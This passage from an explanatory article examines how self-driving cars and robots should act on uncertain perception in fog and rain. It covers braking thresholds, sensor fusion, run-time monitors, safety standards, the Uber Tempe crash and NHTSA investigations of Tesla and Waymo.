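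Adapting a tracker to one condition may not help in another. UDAT, which was adapted to night, scored 48.8 on NAT2021 but 38.9 on AVisT, which also includes rain, snow and fog. Several trackers with no such adaptation scored above 58 on AVisT, although their newer designs probably explain some of the difference.

UMDATrack's training encourages the student and teacher to agree on their confidence as well as on the object's position. Yao and colleagues use this agreement to reduce the effect of wrong labels, but they measure the result only by tracking accuracy. Agreement does not make the confidence correct. If dense fog hides most of a cyclist, the student and teacher may be equally confident about the wrong part of the image. A tracker that has lost its target should report much lower confidence than it does by day.

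## How should a vehicle or robot act on uncertain perception?

A confidence score affects safety only through what the vehicle does with it. Suppose there may be an obstacle ahead of a car, which can either brake or drive on. Braking for nothing has a cost F, which includes delay, discomfort and the risk that the car behind runs into it. Driving into a real obstacle has a much larger cost C. To keep the calculation simple, assume that braking for a real obstacle always prevents the collision and costs nothing. If the probability of an obstacle is p,

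expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of driving on = p × C

Braking is the better choice when

p > F / (F + C)

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 1%. A 50% threshold would be right only if the two were equally bad. In the simulated Openpilot crash described earlier, the camera's confidence was 13.5%, below the system's 50% threshold. If that confidence had been calibrated, it would have been ample reason to brake.

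### How a wrong score changes the choice

Two of the invented shifts from earlier show how miscalibration affects this decision. In fog that makes only the objects fainter, a detection scored 0.005 has a 10.5% chance of being real. On the wet evening with four times as much clutter, a detection scored 0.02 has only a 0.5% chance. A car that treats the score as a probability and stops when it is above 1% would wrongly keep driving in the fog and stop needlessly on the wet evening.

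| Condition | Score | Real probability | Choice based on the score | Expected cost | Expected cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, fainter objects | 0.005 | 10.5% | drive on | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Wet evening, more clutter | 0.02 | 0.5% | brake | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The mistake in fog is far more expensive each time it happens, but the one on the wet evening could happen more often.

Calibration matters most near the probability at which the car should start braking. A detection scored 0.9 that is right only 60% of the time is badly calibrated, but the car should brake for it either way. Mistaking a 10% probability for 0.5%, or the reverse, changes the decision. Computing D-ECE only on detections scored above 0.30 leaves out these low scores, and a system with an operating threshold of 0.5 discards the detections before it can compare the consequences of braking and not braking.

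How harmful each kind of error is also changes from moment to moment. A collision is worse at higher speed, and a needless stop is worse with a lorry close behind, so no single threshold suits every situation, even for a perfectly calibrated detector.

### Slowing down

A car can also slow down while it gathers more information. Suppose slowing down costs a tenth as much as a needless stop if the road is clear, and prevents 80% of the collision cost if it is not. With the same collision cost as before, the car should drive on if the probability that the road is blocked is below 0.13%, slow down between 0.13% and 4.3%, and stop above that. In the fog example, the score of 0.005 would now make the car slow down, for an expected cost of 2.2 instead of 10.4. Stopping would still be better, but the miscalibrated score is much less harmful.

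Slowing down also lets the car stop within the distance at which its detector works. The distance needed is

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

If fog reduces reliable detection to 30 metres, a car with a one-second reaction time that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within that distance from speeds up to 53 km/h. If a slippery road halves the braking rate, the maximum falls to 41 km/h. Choosing a safe speed therefore requires knowing the detection range in the current fog, which the confidence score for a single object does not give.

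A robotaxi case from 2026 shows that slowing down can be the wrong response. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The stated problem was this response. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) puts the recall at up to 3,791 vehicles.

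### Handing over, stopping or staying away

A car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to take over. If fog limits the detection range to 30 metres, the car has to start the handover when visibility gets worse, because waiting until it detects an obstacle would be far too late. A robotaxi may have nobody on board to take over.

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in its lane in fog becomes an obstacle that other drivers may not see, so it needs to find a place to pull over using the same degraded sensors. A drone can hover or land, but hovering drains its battery and landing requires a clear spot. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it needs another way to keep flying safely.

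The remaining option is to avoid the conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted its service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Such a restriction relies on predicting where the water will be rather than on the car recognising deep water.

### When a second sensor helps

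Two sensors can reduce missed obstacles or false alarms, depending on how the system combines them. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of obstacles and give a false alarm in 2% of clear situations, independently of each other.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 2% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 4% |
| Brake only if both report it | 9.75% | 0.04% |

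The camera check for radar-detected obstacles described earlier follows the last rule. It can prevent phantom braking, but if the camera misses an obstacle in fog, the check can make the vehicle ignore a correct radar reading.

The figures also assume that the sensors fail independently, but bad weather can impair them at the same time. Suppose two sensors each miss 0.5% of obstacles in normal conditions, which make up 98% of driving, and 25% in heavy spray, which makes up the other 2%. Each misses about 1% overall, so multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss about one obstacle in 10,000. But even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss the same obstacle 6.25% of the time in spray, which raises the overall rate of joint misses to about one in 800. Tests of sensor combinations therefore need to count joint failures in the worst conditions instead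 of multiplying average miss rates.

### What false alarms cost

A car that makes ten braking decisions per second makes 36,000 per hour. If one in a million is a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Drivers who experience this may stop trusting the system or switch it off, and the simple formula does not account for that.

Official evidence on the direct danger of unexpected braking is mixed. NHTSA closed an investigation into the problem on 29 June 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) says the investigation began in 2022. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports. The complaints described cars that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no vehicle or obstacle ahead. NHTSA closed the case partly because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was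 low, but added that it had not ruled out a safety defect.

Developers can also go too far in suppressing false alarms. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group programmed its test cars to hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting a sudden hazard, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. At 72 km/h, a car travels 20 metres in that time.

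### The Tempe crash

This delay was in force on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of these cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car had detected in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

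| Seconds before impact | Sensor and class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | radar: vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | lidar: unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | lidar: vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | lidar: vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | lidar: switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | lidar: bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | lidar: bicycle | along the next lane |
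| 1.5 | lidar: unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | lidar: bicycle | in the car's path |

The system also used cameras to detect and classify objects, but the NTSB's timeline lists radar or lidar as the source of every classification. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor failures.

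Each time the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown it moving steadily across the road. Instead, the system predicted that the object was standing still or, if classified as a vehicle or bicycle, that it would follow its lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

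The car had enough time to stop. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under those limits, a car at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop, excluding reaction time, and this one was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. But the system did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

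The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the six seconds before impact, she didn't look back at the road until about one second was left. Handing control to a person is a weak fallback if that person has little to do for long periods.

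The car had another safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its braking system in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

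The NTSB traced the failed prediction to the changing classes, the discarded history and a design that ignored jaywalking, not to miscalibrated confidence. The repeated changes of class could have warned that the system had not reliably identified the object. A tracker can keep an object's position and speed even when its class is uncertain, and Uber later changed its system to do this. Uber also allowed the car to brake as hard as its limits permit to reduce the severity of a collision.

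### Noticing that perception has got worse

A run-time monitor checks whether perception still works well enough for the vehicle or robot to keep operating. It can use image-level uncertainty, innovation tests or disagreement between sensors, but it also needs a rule for how to respond to these signals.

The anomaly score that Mao and colleagues used on their small robot car averages the image reconstruction error over several frames, so that a brief flicker in exposure does not count as an anomaly. Averaging makes the score steadier but slower to respond, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during each extra second of delay. The score also reaches its maximum when the error is two standard deviations above normal. If light fog raises the error that far, the score will not rise any further when the fog becomes dense.

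A monitor should also track how much of the scene the system reports on. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested a search-and-rescue robot's image segmenter, which labels pixels instead of drawing boxes. When the segmenter moved from simulated to real images of the same disaster arena, its calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.035 and its accuracy on labelled pixels rose from 54% to 98.5%. But the share of pixels it labelled fell from 6.0% to 1.0%, which a monitor that tracked only confidence would have missed.

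For the robot's terrain classifier, standard conformal prediction returned all four terrain types for every image patch. These sets always included the true type, so the coverage guarantee held, but the robot could not use them to decide where to walk.

False alarms also make monitors less useful. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1% of driving hours, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those hours and in 2% of the others. Only about a third of its alarms would be justified. If every alarm requires the driver to take over, drivers may learn to ignore them.

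### The investigation into Tesla's driver assistance

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, centers on whether its monitor for degraded camera visibility works. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software to do this monitoring. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility.

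On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. This step typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency was checking whether six more crashes were linked.

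Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of them, so it apparently would not have helped in the other six.

The investigation was still at this stage in the latest official document, a letter of 2 July 2026 that required answers by 12 August. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) treated the case as current on 5 December and mentioned no recall or closure, but the article is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence. The alleged defect, which NHTSA has not established, is a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The allegation does not concern the calibration of detection scores.

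A blocked camera poses a similar problem at low speed. Electrek also reports on a closed investigation into Tesla's remote parking feature, which hit parked vehicles after failing to detect a camera blockage. In January 2025, Tesla released updates so its software would miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Four documents set out how developers should deal with such limits:

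- ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when low sun blinds a working camera. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from the known ones, and gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI components in road vehicles. It covers their safety requirements, the data used to train and test them, and monitoring after release.
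- UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represents them, and monitor whether inputs stay within them during use.

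None of these sets a maximum calibration error or a confidence threshold for all detectors. The developer has to choose the measures and justify them for the particular use.

The EU AI Act is similarly general. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and Article 13 requires enough information for users to interpret the output. Argüello Ron and colleagues conclude that developers should report accuracy together with calibration, the share of the scene labelled and the behaviour of conformal sets. They note that a search-and-rescue robot may count as high-risk, depending on its use. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves most of these duties to existing sector laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account when they are updated.

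As adopted in 2024, the Act set the high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists directly and on 2 August 2027 for AI safety components of regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the duties may begin later than the Act originally specified.

An investigation can ask for much more detail than a general standard. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter to Tesla, the agency requests:

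- the confidence value that triggers each alert to the driver
- the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from when an obscured area comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from then to the alert
- correct and wrong detection counts for the software that detects degraded vision, with its thresholds
- any increase in missed detections caused by changes meant to reduce false braking

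The letter also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Even a correct estimate of degraded vision does little good if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

### How many failure-free trials are enough?

To support a claim that a system fails in fewer than one of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, a developer might test it until it has gone long enough without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

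n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials required in the middle row to about 47,000. To support a claim of less than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h would take more than eight years to cover that distance.

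Consecutive video frames are not independent, so they do not count as separate trials. A kilometre or trip counts as a trial only if it includes the situation being tested. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test fleet had driven the route where it happened about 50,000 times. If those trips had been independent trials without failures, they would have supported a failure rate below about one in 17,000 trips. But the cars had probably met someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk, on very few of them. Operators could also take over during the trips, which may have hidden failures.

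A change of conditions weakens the evidence further. Suppose a car passes 30,000 trials without a failure, 600 of them in fog. This supports an overall failure rate below one in 10,000. But 600 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 200 in fog, even if the car never fails elsewhere. If the developer moves the service to a city where 20% of encounters happen in fog, the overall rate could be one in 1,000, ten times the limit suggested by the tests. If the new city also has snow and the tests included none, they set no limit on how often the car might fail in snow.

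The developer would need about 30,000 failure-free encounters in fog to claim a rate of one failure in 10,000 for fog itself. Simulation can supply that many, but they are good evidence only if the system fails in simulation about as often as it does on the road. The search-and-rescue segmenter labelled six times as much of the scene in simulation as in reality, so its simulated successes would have been a poor guide to how it behaved in the real arena. Trials run before a software update have the same problem, because they tested a different version. An update that reduces false braking may do so by making the car less likely to brake for a pedestrian in fog.
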